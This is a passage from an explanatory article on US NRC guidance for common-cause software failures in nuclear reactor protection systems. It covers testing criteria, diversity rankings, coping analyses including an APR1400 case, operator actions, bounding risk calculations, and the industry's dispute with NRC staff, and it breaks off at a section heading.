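**Testing.** An applicant can argue that its tests have found every latent design defect and that it has corrected them all. This is a much stronger claim than a low failure rate, so the criteria are severe. The tests must cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs. For an analogue input such as a temperature, they must cover the entire operating range and readings above and below it. They must also exercise every path through the logic and every change from one mode of operation to another. Testers must compare all the outputs with results they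 specified in advance. The tested system must accurately represent the one the plant will install. The tests may omit only unused inputs that the system can force into a safe state.

Few devices are simple enough to test with every possible sequence of inputs. A device with ten on-off inputs has 1,024 possible input combinations. If its response depends on the last two combinations it received, there are about a million sequences to test, and a machine running a thousand tests a second could finish in under 20 minutes. With twenty inputs, there are about 1.1 trillion sequences, and the same machine would need about 35 years.

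Random testing cannot meet these criteria, however long it continues. The million cases that Knight and Leveson ran are a small sample of the inputs such a program could receive. Even complete testing shows only that a system behaves as its designers specified, so a system built to mistaken requirements will pass if the testers derive their expected results from those same requirements.

**Alternative methods.** An applicant may also propose a technique that the guidance does not describe. The NRC's example is a watchdog timer, a device that puts the plant equipment into a safe state if a program stops sending it regular signals. The timer must not depend on the digital system's software. The applicant must identify the vulnerabilities that the technique addresses and explain how, and under what conditions, it addresses them. The applicant must also give a technical basis, including how it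 will demonstrate that the technique works. If it found the vulnerabilities through a hazard analysis, it must show that the analysis is sufficiently correct and complete.

These conditions prevent an applicant from getting general credit for a useful device. A watchdog timer can catch a program that has frozen, but not one that keeps sending its regular signals while calculating the wrong answer. Preckshot added that such timers had proved difficult to implement reliably. If the NRC has already approved a method, the review is shorter, and staff mainly check that the applicant uses it for the approved purpose and justifies any deviation.

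For systems of lower or lowest safety significance, the applicant can use a qualitative assessment to argue that the likelihood of a common-cause failure is "sufficiently low", without ruling it out by diversity or exhaustive testing. "Sufficiently low" means that the failure is much less likely than the other kinds of failure that the plant's safety analysis report already considers. The applicant bases the argument on the system's design features, the quality of the process that produced it, and its record in use. The applicant must also support it with failure analyses, which trace the effects of faults in individual parts.

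The NRC lets a good operating record make up for some uncertainty about the design or development process, but it does not accept this less rigorous kind of argument for a reactor trip system.

### Tracing a failure through the plant

Applicants often cannot rule out every common-cause failure in a large system, so they have to find out what each remaining failure would do. The NRC's standard method comes from NUREG/CR-6303, a 1994 report by Preckshot, an engineer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. He wrote that listing every possible software error was impossible "on any relevant human time scale" and unnecessary, because many different errors produce the same wrong outputs.

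The analyst first redraws the protection system as a diagram of connected blocks. A block is the smallest part of the system whose internal failures, including software errors, can credibly be expected not to spread to other parts. Typical blocks are a computer, a local network and a programmable controller. Each boundary between blocks is an engineering claim that needs support. Two computers may be separate blocks if they share no memory, send data in only one direction and check incoming data before using it. Applicants sometimes argue that two programs on one computer are separate because the operating system keeps them apart. Preckshot considered this argument difficult to defend because it depends on the operating system having no relevant faults.

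Wyman and Johnson warn that large blocks make the analysis simple but too harsh, because each assumed failure disables so much equipment. If the blocks are very small, nobody can finish the analysis in a reasonable time.

The analyst next decides which blocks to treat as identical. Under Preckshot's guidelines, two blocks that are not exact copies still count as identical unless one common-cause failure is acceptably unlikely to affect both. The analyst may not multiply the failure probabilities of identical blocks.

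The analysis consists mainly of a series of assumed failures. In each, the analyst supposes that one set of identical blocks fails in every channel at once, and that their outputs take the most harmful credible values. If a block contains software, its outputs may bear no relation to its inputs, because only the software connected them. The other blocks work correctly but respond to whatever the failed blocks send them.

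For example, suppose a pipe leaks and the coolant pressure drops, but four processors running the same program all report normal pressure. The voting equipment works correctly, but it receives four normal readings and so does nothing. The analyst then looks for something else that would respond. Perhaps a separate analogue circuit measures the pressure in the containment building, which rises as steam escapes, and can shut down the reactor and start the cooling. If it acts soon enough, the plant has a defence against that failure during that accident. The analyst repeats the exercise for every event in the accident analysis and every set of identical blocks.

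Some of the failures Preckshot wanted analysts to look for involve more than a protection system that fails to act. If the control and protection systems share a sensor, a fault in it might cause the control system to disturb the reactor and also hide the disturbance from the protection system. An accident can also change conditions so much that the sensors give misleading readings. Improving the program would not help with that, and the usual defence is to measure a different quantity as well.

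The method gives little credit to a system's ability to check itself. Preckshot's example of suitable assumptions is that self-diagnostic software detects only the malfunctions its designers anticipated and misses their own unintended errors. The Turkey Point controllers, which stayed in self-test when needed, illustrate the risk of relying on self-checks.

For each weakness, the applicant has to show that the plant has enough diversity to cope, describe a correction, or justify leaving the weakness in place. Many weaknesses in Preckshot's examples later disappeared, some because engineers changed the design and others because the analysts had incomplete or inaccurate information about it. Revision 9 therefore tells reviewers to check that the applicant has documented and justified any assumptions that fill gaps in the design documents. It also allows some unresolved weaknesses case by case.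 For instance, an applicant might argue that operators would detect a small leak in a pipe before the pipe broke completely, but it would need to support this with an analysis of the pipe, the leak detectors and the operators' procedures.

How severe the remaining consequences may be, and how much risk the applicant may leave unaddressed, depends on limits that the next section explains.

### Relying on other equipment or on operators

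If the analysis finds that a failure would disable a safety function, an applicant commonly responds with a diverse means, which can be existing plant equipment, a new system or an action by the operators.

Many plants already have separate equipment to shut the reactor down if the control rods fail to drop when they should. To rely on this equipment, the applicant must show that it would respond to the same events as the new digital system, that it is well enough made to work in the conditions those events create, and that the same common-cause failure could not disable both. The NRC asks reviewers to look particularly for connections and shared resources that the applicant has left out.

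The equipment need not be safety-related. Control systems in continuous use, such as those that regulate the water level in a steam generator, do not have to meet additional quality standards. But the applicant must demonstrate that a standby system will work reliably, because it may sit idle for years. One likely reason for the distinction is that staff quickly notice when a system they use all day stops working.

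A new diverse system has to meet similar conditions. It can also create a new dependency if it operates the same pumps and valves as the main system. Plants may then use a priority module, which selects the command that takes effect when two conflict. The module must always put safety commands ahead of routine ones. It is also shared, so two otherwise different systems may depend on it.

An operator can serve as the diverse means if the action is feasible and reliable. The applicant has to show this through a human-factors evaluation, which examines whether people can do the task with the equipment, information and time they would have. Preckshot required enough time for operators to analyse the situation, decide, act, and correct their own reasonably likely mistakes. The common-cause failure must not have corrupted the displays they need.

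Misleading displays can make a partial failure more dangerous than a complete one. The NRC describes a case in which one channel of the emergency cooling system starts by mistake while the instruments show that the whole system has started. Operators may take longer to discover and correct this than if no start signal had been sent. An applicant that relies on operators therefore has to consider false indications as well as missing ones.

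The manual controls should also connect downstream of the equipment that the common-cause failure could affect. A start signal normally travels from the sensors through a processor and voting logic to the pump. If the operator's button sends its signal into the processor, and the processor's program has failed, the button may do nothing. The button protects the plant from a software failure only if its signal bypasses the software, for example through a wire that runs directly to the pump's starting circuit.

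The same test applies to operators' displays. The NRC notes that an upgraded plant may be able to satisfy point 4 by keeping its old analogue displays and controls. This may not work if the new digital platform supplies the signals to those displays, because an analogue dial could then show the same wrong number as a screen.

Under the NRC's criteria for point 4, the applicant must identify the minimum set of displays and controls that operators need for the most important safety functions. The plant must have written procedures for using them and train its operators to follow those procedures. If a plant has permission to keep one channel permanently out of service, the manual controls must work on at least one channel that is in service.

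### How different is different enough?

All of these arguments depend on a judgement that two things are diverse. Preckshot divided diversity into six kinds and ranked the ways of achieving each. The table gives the ways he ranked most and least effective for each kind.

| Kind of diversity | Most effective form | Least effective form |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Different technologies, such as analogue and digital | Different arrangements of components |
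| Equipment | Different manufacturers with fundamentally different designs | Different versions of one design |
| Functional | Different physical mechanisms, such as control rods and boron | Different response times |
| Human | Different companies | Different testers, installers or certifiers |
| Signal | Different quantities, sensed through different physical effects | The same quantity, sensed by a second set of similar sensors |
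| Software | Different algorithms, logic and program structure | Different programming languages |

Differences in design rank above differences in manufacturer, so two fundamentally different designs from one manufacturer rank above one design made by two. In the most extreme case, Preckshot wrote, two suppliers might buy the same circuit board and sell it under their own labels. He gave little weight to differences in programming language because modern languages have similar features and do not force programmers to choose different methods. An unfamiliar company may add real diversity but also make basic errors that an experienced one would avoid.

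No kind of diversity is sufficient in every case. Preckshot thought reviewers could easily accept an analogue system as diverse from a digital one, but that two digital systems would need different computers from different manufacturers, plus some difference either in software or in both function and signals. If one developer supplied both systems on similar equipment, the applicant would probably need both different software and a difference in function or signals. Wyman and Johnson regard functional and signal diversity as especially strong. This fits the evidence from N-version programming, because equipment that measures something else, or protects the core by another mechanism, has to solve a different problem.

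The NRC was once more willing to accept a difference in suppliers. Under its 1996 guidelines, two digital systems that performed the same function counted as adequately diverse if they came from different vendors. The National Research Council's *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997) criticised this as "nameplate" diversity, because a few processors and operating systems were so widely used that computers from different manufacturers often contained identical parts. The committee knew of no evidence against assuming that digital hardware with truly different designs fails independently, but it rejected that assumption for separately written software.

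In one of its examples, a mathematician reported in 1990 that the mathematics program MACSYMA gave −4/3 as the area under a certain curve between 0 and 1. The correct answer is 4/3, and the curve never falls below zero, so a negative answer should have looked wrong. Readers tried the same problem on four other programs. Three gave the same wrong answer and one gave the right one. Different teams had developed the programs in different languages and even different countries, and people had used them for years. A regulator who checked only the vendors' names, or even checked the source code for copying, could have accepted any two of them as independent.

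Applicants could use Preckshot's categories to describe how two systems differed, but not to decide when they had added enough differences. According to the NRC's *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems*, a 2010 report known as NUREG/CR-7007, applicants typically concluded that human diversity was the kind they could use with the least uncertainty about the NRC's response. Yet Preckshot had called human diversity the hardest kind to assess.

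The 2010 report tried to establish how much diversity is enough. Its researchers, mostly at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, examined practice in aerospace, aviation, chemical plants, railways and foreign nuclear plants, and drew on expert opinion. They identified three broad strategies:

- Strategy A combines fundamentally different technologies, such as analogue and digital equipment.
- Strategy B combines distinct approaches within one technology, such as a general-purpose microprocessor and a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits engineers configure for a particular task.
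- Strategy C combines variations on one approach, such as two microprocessors with different architectures.

The researchers paired each strategy with further differences they considered appropriate, and developed a method for scoring the amount of diversity in a design.

The NRC tells reviewers that a diversity score should not be the sole basis for justifying adequate diversity, because nobody has benchmarked the scoring method against an outside measure, ideally how often the systems actually fail together. Without that check, a high score shows that a design has many of the differences that experts value and other industries use, but not how much those differences reduce joint failures. A single shared component could matter more than all of them. The score can still help an engineer compare two proposals or notice that one kind of diversity is missing.

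### What "unlikely" requires

Under the policy's central test, an applicant must document why a diverse means is "unlikely to be subject to the same" common-cause failure. The applicant has to explain why the particular cause that disables the first system would leave the second one working. The applicant does not have to prove that a joint failure is impossible, and the NRC sets no probability that would count as unlikely.

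A general statement that two systems are independent is not enough. The applicant needs to show that the backup would still work under each common-cause failure it is meant to cover, because an argument that holds for one failure may not hold for another. An analogue backup may be safe from a bug in the digital system's program but vulnerable to a wrong trip limit that engineers calculated once and used in both systems. A second digital system may have its own program and limits but use the same network as the first.

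The applicant's evidence consists mostly of facts about the design: what each system measures, what logic it follows, who built it, which tools and resources it uses, and where its signals enter the plant equipment. Reviewers with different expertise check different parts. An instrumentation specialist might judge whether a backup is sufficiently independent, while a reactor engineer examines whether it would act in time to protect the core.

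Once reviewers accept that a block is diverse from the failed one, they may assume that it works as designed for the rest of that analysis. They do not give partial credit to a backup that might share some of the failures, or estimate how often it would. The applicant therefore does not have to calculate a joint failure rate that it could not support with data, but the result depends heavily on whether the judgement of diversity was right.

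Wyman and Johnson acknowledged that such judgements are "not particularly objective" and depend on the skill of the engineers who make them. Through poor analysis, engineers can reject a sound system or approve a weak one. In their experience, undue optimism was the much more common mistake.

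## What if the safeguards fail together anyway?

If an applicant cannot rule out a common-cause failure, it can calculate whether the plant would survive one. Engineers call this a coping analysis. It builds on Preckshot's method of tracing failures through the plant.

### The steps of a coping analysis

1. The analyst postulates that the shared software fails in every channel.
2. The analyst combines it with one event from the plant's accident analysis, which covers a fixed list of mishaps from a turbine shutdown to a broken coolant pipe. The software has already failed when the event begins.
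3. The analyst removes every function that the software served, including any display or manual control whose signal passes through it.
4. The analyst credits only what the failure leaves unaffected, such as diverse equipment, ordinary control systems on other computers, and operators who still have working instruments.
5. The analyst calculates how the plant responds, usually with a computer model of the core, the coolant and the containment building.
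6. The analyst compares the result with set limits, then returns to the second step with the next event.

If a result exceeds the limits, the applicant has to find another defence. It might add an automatic backup or make an existing one respond sooner.

### Realistic and conservative assumptions

A coping analysis may use realistic, best-estimate assumptions because the NRC classes the failure as beyond the design basis. The analyst may assume that the plant starts in its normal condition and that everything not affected by the common-cause failure works. Ordinary accident analysis, by contrast, assumes that one further piece of equipment fails.

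The coping analysis already combines two unlikely things, an accident and the loss of the software in every channel. Adding unfavourable starting conditions and an extra breakdown would make the combination far less likely still. For the same reason, the analyst considers each event alone. When analysing a loss of grid power, for example, the analyst doesn't have to assume that a pipe breaks as well.

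The choice of assumptions can decide whether a plant passes. Suppose operators can start a pump 30 minutes after an accident. If the core would overheat after 25 minutes under conservative assumptions and after 40 under realistic ones, the plant passes only the realistic analysis. An applicant may still use conservative methods, and passing under them makes the case stronger.

Only the rest of the plant gets this favourable treatment. The analyst still assumes that the common-cause failure is certain.

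### How much harm the limits allow

Revision 9 of the NRC's guidance sets different limits for events of different severity. A plant is likely to go through expected disturbances, such as a turbine shutdown, during its life. Accidents, such as a large pipe breaking, are much rarer.

| Event | Limit on radiation | Barriers that must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Expected disturbance together with the common-cause failure | 10% of the dose guideline | The boundary that contains the reactor coolant |
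| Accident together with the common-cause failure | The full dose guideline | The coolant boundary and the containment building |
| Spurious operation that the common-cause failure causes | The limits in the plant's safety report or its application | As in the safety report or application |

For new reactor designs, federal regulations set the guideline at 250 millisieverts for a person who spends two hours at the edge of the plant's exclusion area. The limit for an expected disturbance is then 25 millisieverts.

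These limits allow some damage to the plant. For example, fuel may fail in an accident if the barriers hold and the dose stays low enough. A plant can meet the limits even if the accident leaves it permanently unusable, because the test is whether the public remains protected.

### A worked case: the APR1400

*CCF Coping Analysis for the APR1400* (2013) applies the method to a Korean reactor design. The Korean power companies KEPCO and KHNP prepared it for their application to the NRC. The public version omits many values but gives the main timings and the reasoning.

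The APR1400 is a pressurised-water reactor. Hot water at high pressure carries heat from the core to the steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water to drive the turbine. The protection software runs on one common type of controller, and the analysis assumes that every safety function on those controllers fails. In this scenario, the plant loses its main automatic reactor trip, emergency coolant injection, containment spray, closure of the steam valves, and backup water supply to the steam generators. It also loses a display system that runs on the same controllers, although the designers class that system as non-safety.

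Several systems and controls still work. A diverse protection system, with different hardware and software, can trip the reactor when coolant or containment pressure gets too high. It can also start coolant injection and the backup water supply. The ordinary control systems run on other computers. Operators have switches wired to a module downstream of the failed software, and displays that take sensor signals before they reach the failed processors.

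The engineers first assessed every event on the list by judgement and hand calculation. Many needed no further work. For instance, the response to a fuel assembly dropped during refuelling does not depend on a reactor trip or emergency cooling, so losing those functions makes no difference. The engineers then simulated eight of the events by computer.

The most demanding event was the break of a large coolant pipe. KEPCO & KHNP note that applicants could once omit it by arguing that it was improbable or that a leak would give warning, but that the NRC had stopped accepting those arguments.

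When the pipe breaks, water pours out and the pressure drops, which lets tanks of reserve water empty into the reactor without a signal from a computer. The tanks soon run dry, the water level falls again and the fuel is exposed. Without further injection, the core could be damaged within five minutes. Operators have a switch that starts the injection pumps, but the analysis does not rely on anything they do in the first 30 minutes.

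The designers therefore added automatic coolant injection to the diverse protection system. In the second simulation, low coolant pressure triggers that system, four pumps start, and the water level recovers. The metal cladding around the fuel stays within its limit of 1,204°C. This result depends partly on the realistic assumption that all four pumps work. But the coping analysis led to the design change by finding a case in which the existing backups were too slow.

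Other events needed less from the diverse system:

| Event | What protects the plant | Calculated result |
|---|---|---|
| Too much water flows to the steam generators, which cools the reactor and raises its power | Ordinary control systems, then a manual shutdown at 30 minutes | No fuel fails |
| The coolant pumps lose their power supply | The same power loss releases the control rods after about 5.6 seconds | No fuel fails |
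| A steam generator tube bursts | Operators shut down the reactor and isolate the leak, starting at 30 minutes | No fuel fails, and doses stay within the limit |
| A steam pipe breaks inside the containment | The diverse system trips the reactor after 3.15 seconds, and operators start the containment spray at 30 minutes | Containment pressure stays below its limit |
| A steam pipe breaks outside the containment | The diverse system trips the reactor once the steam generators run low, and operators close the steam valves at 30 minutes | Some fuel may fail, but doses stay within the guideline |

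All these results depend on the diverse system surviving the software failure. The coping analysis assumes that it does, and the companies argued for this in a separate report. If that argument is wrong, the five-minute calculation describes what would happen after a large pipe break. The analysis also leaves out fires, earthquakes and floods, which could damage several systems at once.

The figures come from the first version of the analysis, from 2013. Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power's *Submittal of Revised Technical Reports for APR1400 Design Certification* (2018) included a second revision. The NRC (2018) completed its final safety evaluation of the design that September and certified the design in 2019. Because the NRC approved the design after the revisions, its approval does not confirm every figure from 2013.

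Operating plants go through a similar review when they replace old equipment. Constellation's *Review of Limerick Generating Station Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2022) contains a coping analysis for two reactors in Pennsylvania, where the company wanted to replace several analogue safety systems with one digital system. The NRC approved the change more than three years later, after thirty supplementary letters. In *Limerick Generating Station, Units 1 and 2* (2026), the NRC cited "reasonable assurance" that the change would not endanger the public. The approval required Constellation to finish testing critical hardware, including its resistance to earthquakes, before restarting each reactor with the new system.

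### When equipment acts at the wrong time

A software defect can also make a protection system act when it shouldn't, which is called spurious operation. The reactor keeps running normally if the system fails silently on a day when it isn't needed, but if the system wrongly closes the main steam valves, the reactor suddenly loses its usual way of getting rid of heat.

Analysts therefore consider a silent failure in combination with normal operation, a disturbance or an accident, because it does harm only when the plant needs the lost function. They treat spurious operation as the initial event, and the NRC does not ask them to add a separate accident.

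Operators usually notice spurious operation, because instruments on the pump or valve show that it has moved. They may still take a long time to work out why, especially if other displays are misleading. Some defects stay hidden through testing and start-up and cause a false action only when a particular set of signals arrives.

Spurious operation is also harder to analyse completely. A silent system has only one outcome to consider, but a faulty system that controls 20 on/off devices could leave them in more than a million combinations. Analysts need some way to find the harmful ones. Physical limits rule out a few. In the APR1400, for example, the injection pumps cannot force water into the reactor when the coolant pressure is higher than they can produce.

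The APR1400 coping analysis mostly avoids the problem, because it assumes that failed software leaves equipment as it was, so that a closed valve stays closed. This assumption is more lenient than Preckshot's method, in which the failed software sends the most harmful credible commands. KEPCO & KHNP's *Control System CCF Analysis* (2014) covers the ordinary control systems separately.

*Treatment of Spurious Actuations in Branch Technical Position 7-19* (Burzynski, 2020) criticised a draft of the NRC's guidance on this subject for not clearly separating the spurious actions a plant must handle under ordinary rules from those that count as beyond the design basis. It also pointed out that analysts had no method for spurious operation comparable to Preckshot's for lost protection. Revision 9 of the guidance addresses the first objection by placing spurious actions from a single failure under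 the ordinary rules and treating those from a shared latent defect as beyond the design basis. It tells reviewers to concentrate on non-safety systems that connect to safety equipment. It does less to address the second objection, because it lets reviewers use its general methods but gives no dedicated procedure for finding dangerous combinations.

### When operators count as a safeguard

An applicant that relies on operators has to show that the operators' actions are feasible and reliable. The NRC expects the applicant's human-factors evaluation to state what people must do and how this relates to the plant's safety limits.

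The main comparison is between the time operators have and the time they need. The plant simulation gives the time available, from the start of the event until the plant would exceed a limit. The human-factors work gives the time operators need to notice the problem, choose a response and carry it out. For the large pipe break in the APR1400, the time available is less than five minutes, so the manual switch cannot serve as the main defence. After a steam pipe breaks inside the containment, the pressure peaks within five minutes, eases, and starts to rise again after about 21 minutes. The pressure is still below its limit when operators start the spray at 30 minutes.

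KEPCO & KHNP based the 30-minute rule on a cautious reading of industry standards. They expected alarms to sound much earlier and operators to respond at once. They counted none of that early work, which leaves a margin for the confusion that is likely when the main protection system has just failed.

The APR1400 analysis also lists which alarms, displays and switches would still work in each of the main events. For example, after a steam generator tube bursts, radiation monitors on the steam lines can show which generator is leaking. Without those monitors, operators might have enough time to act but isolate the wrong generator.

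Operators have to take some actions outside the control room. To open certain relief valves in the APR1400, for example, they would have to go to an equipment room and use local switches. An applicant that relies on such an action must show that people can reach the equipment during the accident and that it will work when they get there.

Under a validation protocol from the Idaho National Laboratory (INL), the team first confirms which manual actions an upgrade affects, which scenarios to use, and whether the displays and revised procedures are complete. It also establishes how much time is available for each action. The team would learn little about how operators would perform in the upgraded plant from a trial with missing displays or old procedures.

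### Setting the probability of failure to one

The risk-informed approach in the NRC's 2023 policy uses the plant's probabilistic risk assessment, a model that combines the frequencies of accidents with the chances that equipment and people fail to stop them. One of its outputs is the core damage frequency, the expected number of core-damaging accidents per year. Another is the large early release frequency, the expected number of accidents per year that release a lot of radioactive material before people nearby can get to safety.

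The analyst runs the model once with no common-cause failure and once with the failure certain to occur, which means setting its probability to 1. The difference is the largest amount of risk that the failure could add. The failure is "not risk significant" if both of these hold:

- The core damage frequency rises by less than one in a million per year.
- The large early release frequency rises by less than one in ten million per year.

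A short calculation shows why the analyst does not need to know how likely the software is to fail. Let *p* be that unknown probability, F₀ the core damage frequency if the software never fails in this way, and F₁ the frequency if it always does. Then:

added risk = *p* × (F₁ − F₀)

Since *p* is at most 1, the added risk is at most F₁ − F₀. If that difference is below the threshold, so is the added risk, whatever the value of *p*.

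Suppose an event that requires the digital system happens once in 100 years. A separate backup fails once in 1,000 demands, and operators then fail to rescue the plant one time in 100. If the software always fails, the core is damaged 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.01 times a year, or once in ten million years. This is a tenth of the threshold, so the plant would still pass.

Without the operators, the added risk would be one in 100,000 per year, ten times the threshold. The applicant could then try to show that the software fails in fewer than one in ten of these events, which would again raise the difficult question of how reliable the software is. The NRC permits a conservative failure probability below 1, but the applicant must justify it, show that the plant still has adequate defence in depth, and examine how the assumption affects the uncertainty of the result.

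The bounding calculation also still depends on one independence claim. It multiplies the failure rates of the backup and the operators, which is valid only if the software failure does not affect either of them. If the same failure blanks half the control room's displays, operators might fail one time in two instead of one in 100. The added risk in the example would then be five in a million per year, and the plant would no longer pass. The NRC therefore requires the model to include any dependencies that the common-cause failure creates, including its effect on operators.

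Many risk models do not represent digital equipment in detail, so an applicant may substitute a failure the model already contains, such as the failure of a whole pumping system, if it is at least as harmful as the real one. The applicant must also show that any effects outside the model are not risk significant. The NRC does not base its decision on the calculated risk alone, and the applicant must still demonstrate sufficient safety margins. Standard design and testing processes are enough to address a failure that is not risk significant. If the failure is significant, the applicant needs stronger justification as the added risk increases.

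Some engineers prefer to estimate the software's failure probability. *Modeling of Digital I&C and Software Common Cause Failures* (Enzinna, Jockenhoevel-Barttfeld and colleagues) describes how the reactor vendor AREVA did this for its own protection system. Experts judged how well the design and development process met an international standard, took a range of failure rates from that standard, and adjusted for complexity. They might give a simple trip on high pressure a failure probability of one in 100,000 per demand. For software that has had little testing, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems in Nuclear*, describe a method that infers the failure probability from the errors developers are likely to make. They call the result a rough estimate.

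Enzinna and colleagues object that overly pessimistic assumptions can hide more realistic failures and make good design features look worthless. They note that AREVA's processors had run for 250 million hours without a common-cause software failure. The objection is fair when engineers are choosing between designs, because a model that assumes the software always fails can't show the benefit of better software. The operating record is weaker evidence about accidents, since most of those hours were presumably routine and a latent defect may only appear under unusual conditions. When the plant passes with the probability of common-cause software failure set to 1, the regulator doesn't have to decide how much weight to give that record.

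## Why has the American guidance been disputed and rewritten?

The nuclear industry and the NRC's staff disagree about how much a good operating record can prove. Industry groups argue that careful engineering makes a common-cause software failure so unlikely that plants should not always need a separate backup. The staff reply that nobody can measure how unlikely such a failure is. Since the 1990s the NRC has rewritten its guidance several times, mostly to give applicants more ways to satisfy it, but the agency still presumes that redundant digital channels can fail together.

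### What has failed in digital plants

Both sides draw on the reports that plants file when equipment fails. *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability*, which Idaho National Laboratory prepared and the NRC published in June 2026, summarises four earlier reviews and adds a new one. The earlier reviews came from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for utilities; the NRC's own staff; Brookhaven National Laboratory; and the European Clearinghouse, which collects lessons from operating plants.

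| Review | Period | Digital events studied | Main findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPRI, 2008 | 1987–2006 | 322 | Redundant equipment had a defect in common in 27 of 49 events in safety systems and 77 of 273 in other systems |
| NRC staff, 1994 | 1990–1993 | 79 | Software errors caused 30 events, people's mistakes in using the equipment 25, electromagnetic interference 15 and random component failures 9 |
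| Brookhaven, 2016 | 2005–2016 | 97 | 18 events were potential or confirmed common-cause failures |
| European Clearinghouse, 2019 | 2013–2018 | 25 | About 35% of the problems arose in design and 23% in operation and maintenance |
| Idaho, 2026 | 2016–2023 | 43 | 23 events involved hardware and 20 software; digital faults caused 19 of about 340 unplanned reactor shutdowns |

EPRI's figures count defects that redundant equipment had in common, whether or not the equipment failed together. EPRI found no case in which a common cause disabled an entire safety system. The only software defect that could have done so was in an automatic self-test, which might have blocked the signal to start emergency coolant injection. This was apparently the Turkey Point fault, and operators could have started the injection by hand. The record is worse for systems outside the safety class, which often share power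 supplies and communication links. Several digital controllers for feedwater, the water that a plant turns into steam, had common-cause failures.

Software design was a minor cause of events in the safety systems that EPRI studied, where hardware failures, human errors and poor procedures were more common. In Idaho's newer count, software accounts for almost half of the events. The share of American event reports that involve digital equipment quadrupled from 1.37% in 2016 to 5.56% in 2023, mostly because the total number of reports fell from 364 to 144. The number of digital events rose only from five to eight.

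John Bickel, an independent engineer who has consulted for the NRC, described one event from these categories in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. It involved core protection calculators, computers that some American plants have used since the late 1970s to work out how close the fuel is to overheating. In the original design, a failed sensor raised an alarm, and staff then put the affected channel into its tripped state. A software update let the program switch to a backup sensor instead. If the backup failed too, the program kept using the last good reading, with no time limit. The calculator might then have failed to detect changes in the core.

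Testing before release missed this error, and a review found it only after the software had run for more than 2,700 hours. The error did no harm because it would have mattered only if several sensors had failed together and the plant had then needed that part of the protection system.

Reviewers do not always classify such events alike. The references published with Bickel's article in Nuclear Engineering International trace the error to a plant's October 2005 report on a shutdown over faulty core protection calculators. The NRC study mentions a 2005 problem with the same type of equipment at the Palo Verde 2 reactor in Arizona, but classifies it as a hardware failure that could have affected several channels. These are probably the same event. If so, the only latent software error in Bickel's data is classified as a hardware failure in Brookhaven's, and with so few cases, one classification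 can change the conclusion.

Other cases have little to do with programming. At Oconee 2 in South Carolina, an incorrect torque value kept valves from closing when they should have sealed the containment building. At another plant, staff discovered years after installation that the relays controlling the emergency diesel generators contained software, and a plant can't assess a common program that it doesn't know it has. At two reactors, overloaded processors blanked the operators' screens, and staff had to transfer control by hand.

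Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Technical Basis for Evaluating Software-Related Common-Cause Failures* also lists causes unrelated to the choice between analogue and digital equipment, including hardware design errors, poor maintenance and wrong trip limits.

### Bickel's case that digital controls are safe enough

Bickel reviewed 208 event reports on the core protection calculators, covering 1979 to 2008, and concluded that digital controls are reliable enough for reactor protection. He found 40 events that involved common-cause failure, and only one of them, the error with the old sensor readings, came from a latent software defect. The rest came from calibration mistakes, wrong limits or constants, and hardware and sensor problems, all of which also occur in analogue systems.

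He then used risk models of four American plants to work out how reliable the trip logic needs to be. Improving it reduced the risk of core damage until it failed about five times in 10,000 demands. Beyond that point further improvement made no measurable difference, because the other parts of the shutdown system accounted for most of the remaining risk. Bickel therefore proposed 0.0005 as a realistic target and compared it with the risk from the one software error he had found:

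failure probability = 8 × (chance that the sensors fail together) × (software errors per hour) × (hours the error stays hidden)

The 8 is the number of sensor combinations that could have triggered the error. His figures give 8 × 0.00084 × 0.00000101 × 2,700, or about 0.000018, which is far below the target.

The weak point is the last factor. Bickel asked what would follow if an error stayed hidden for longer, and his own article suggests an answer. To show that analogue systems also have latent defects, he described two that an analyst found during a risk assessment of the Millstone 1 reactor in Connecticut. In one, the failure of a single relay could have kept the plant from reconnecting its emergency power. In the other, crossed wires would have sent emergency coolant towards a broken pipe instead of the intact one. Each had gone unnoticed for about ten years. If the software error had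 stayed hidden for that long, the formula would give about 0.0006, slightly above the target.

The error rate in the formula also comes from a single event. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert panel that advises the NRC, objected that Bickel's method suits parts that break and then get repaired, whereas a latent software error is present from the start and causes a failure only when particular inputs arrive. Bickel acknowledged this objection.

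His evidence supports a narrower claim, that software has caused few of the common-cause failures seen so far. The Millstone examples also show that hidden design errors existed long before software. This gives regulators good reason to examine old equipment more closely, but it doesn't show that new equipment needs less scrutiny.

### The industry's case for prevention

The industry's main technical argument is that engineers can prevent these failures instead of building a second system to survive them. EPRI's *Protecting Against Digital Common-Cause Failure* (2010) holds that defensive design may protect a plant better than diversity. A defect disables several channels only if something triggers it in all of them at about the same time, so designers can try to remove the triggers as well as the defects. One way is to write simple software that repeats the same steps in every cycle and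 keeps a steady load on the communication network. During an accident, the software then encounters few situations that it hasn't already handled thousands of times.

EPRI argued that diversity necessarily makes a plant more complex and does little against mistaken requirements, which both systems may share. Each extra system that can operate pumps and valves can also operate them at the wrong time. But EPRI conceded that in most cases nobody can prove software free of errors, and it recommended adding diversity where defensive design was not enough.

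The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, tried to turn this argument into an accepted procedure. Its draft *Guidance for Addressing Software Common Cause Failure* (2021), known as NEI 20-07, set out "safe design objectives" taken largely from IEC 61508, an international standard for safety electronics. An applicant would write an assurance case, a structured argument with evidence, to show that its software met the objectives. If the case succeeded, the applicant would no longer have to postulate a common-cause failure of that software, but would still have to analyse other weaknesses, such as the data links between channels.

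The proposal's main evidence was an EPRI review of digital platforms certified to the third of the standard's four levels. The platforms had run for more than 1.6 billion hours, and EPRI found no sign of a common-cause software failure. This record covers only the platforms, meaning the general-purpose equipment and the software that comes with it. Each plant adds its own application software, which determines when the reactor shuts down. That software may have no operating history. The Nuclear Energy Institute openly extrapolated from the platform to the application. It also accepted that no method can guarantee complete and correct requirements.

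Software with a long record of working well can fail in a new setting, even when the software is identical. In the Oak Ridge review *Update on Common-Cause Failure Experience and Mitigation Practices*, Wood, Muhlheim and colleagues (2013) examined nine cases, only two of them from nuclear plants. One was the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. Its two identical guidance units ran software from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. Ariane 5 flew a different path, which produced a number too large for the program to handle, and both units shut down.

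### The staff's case for assuming failure

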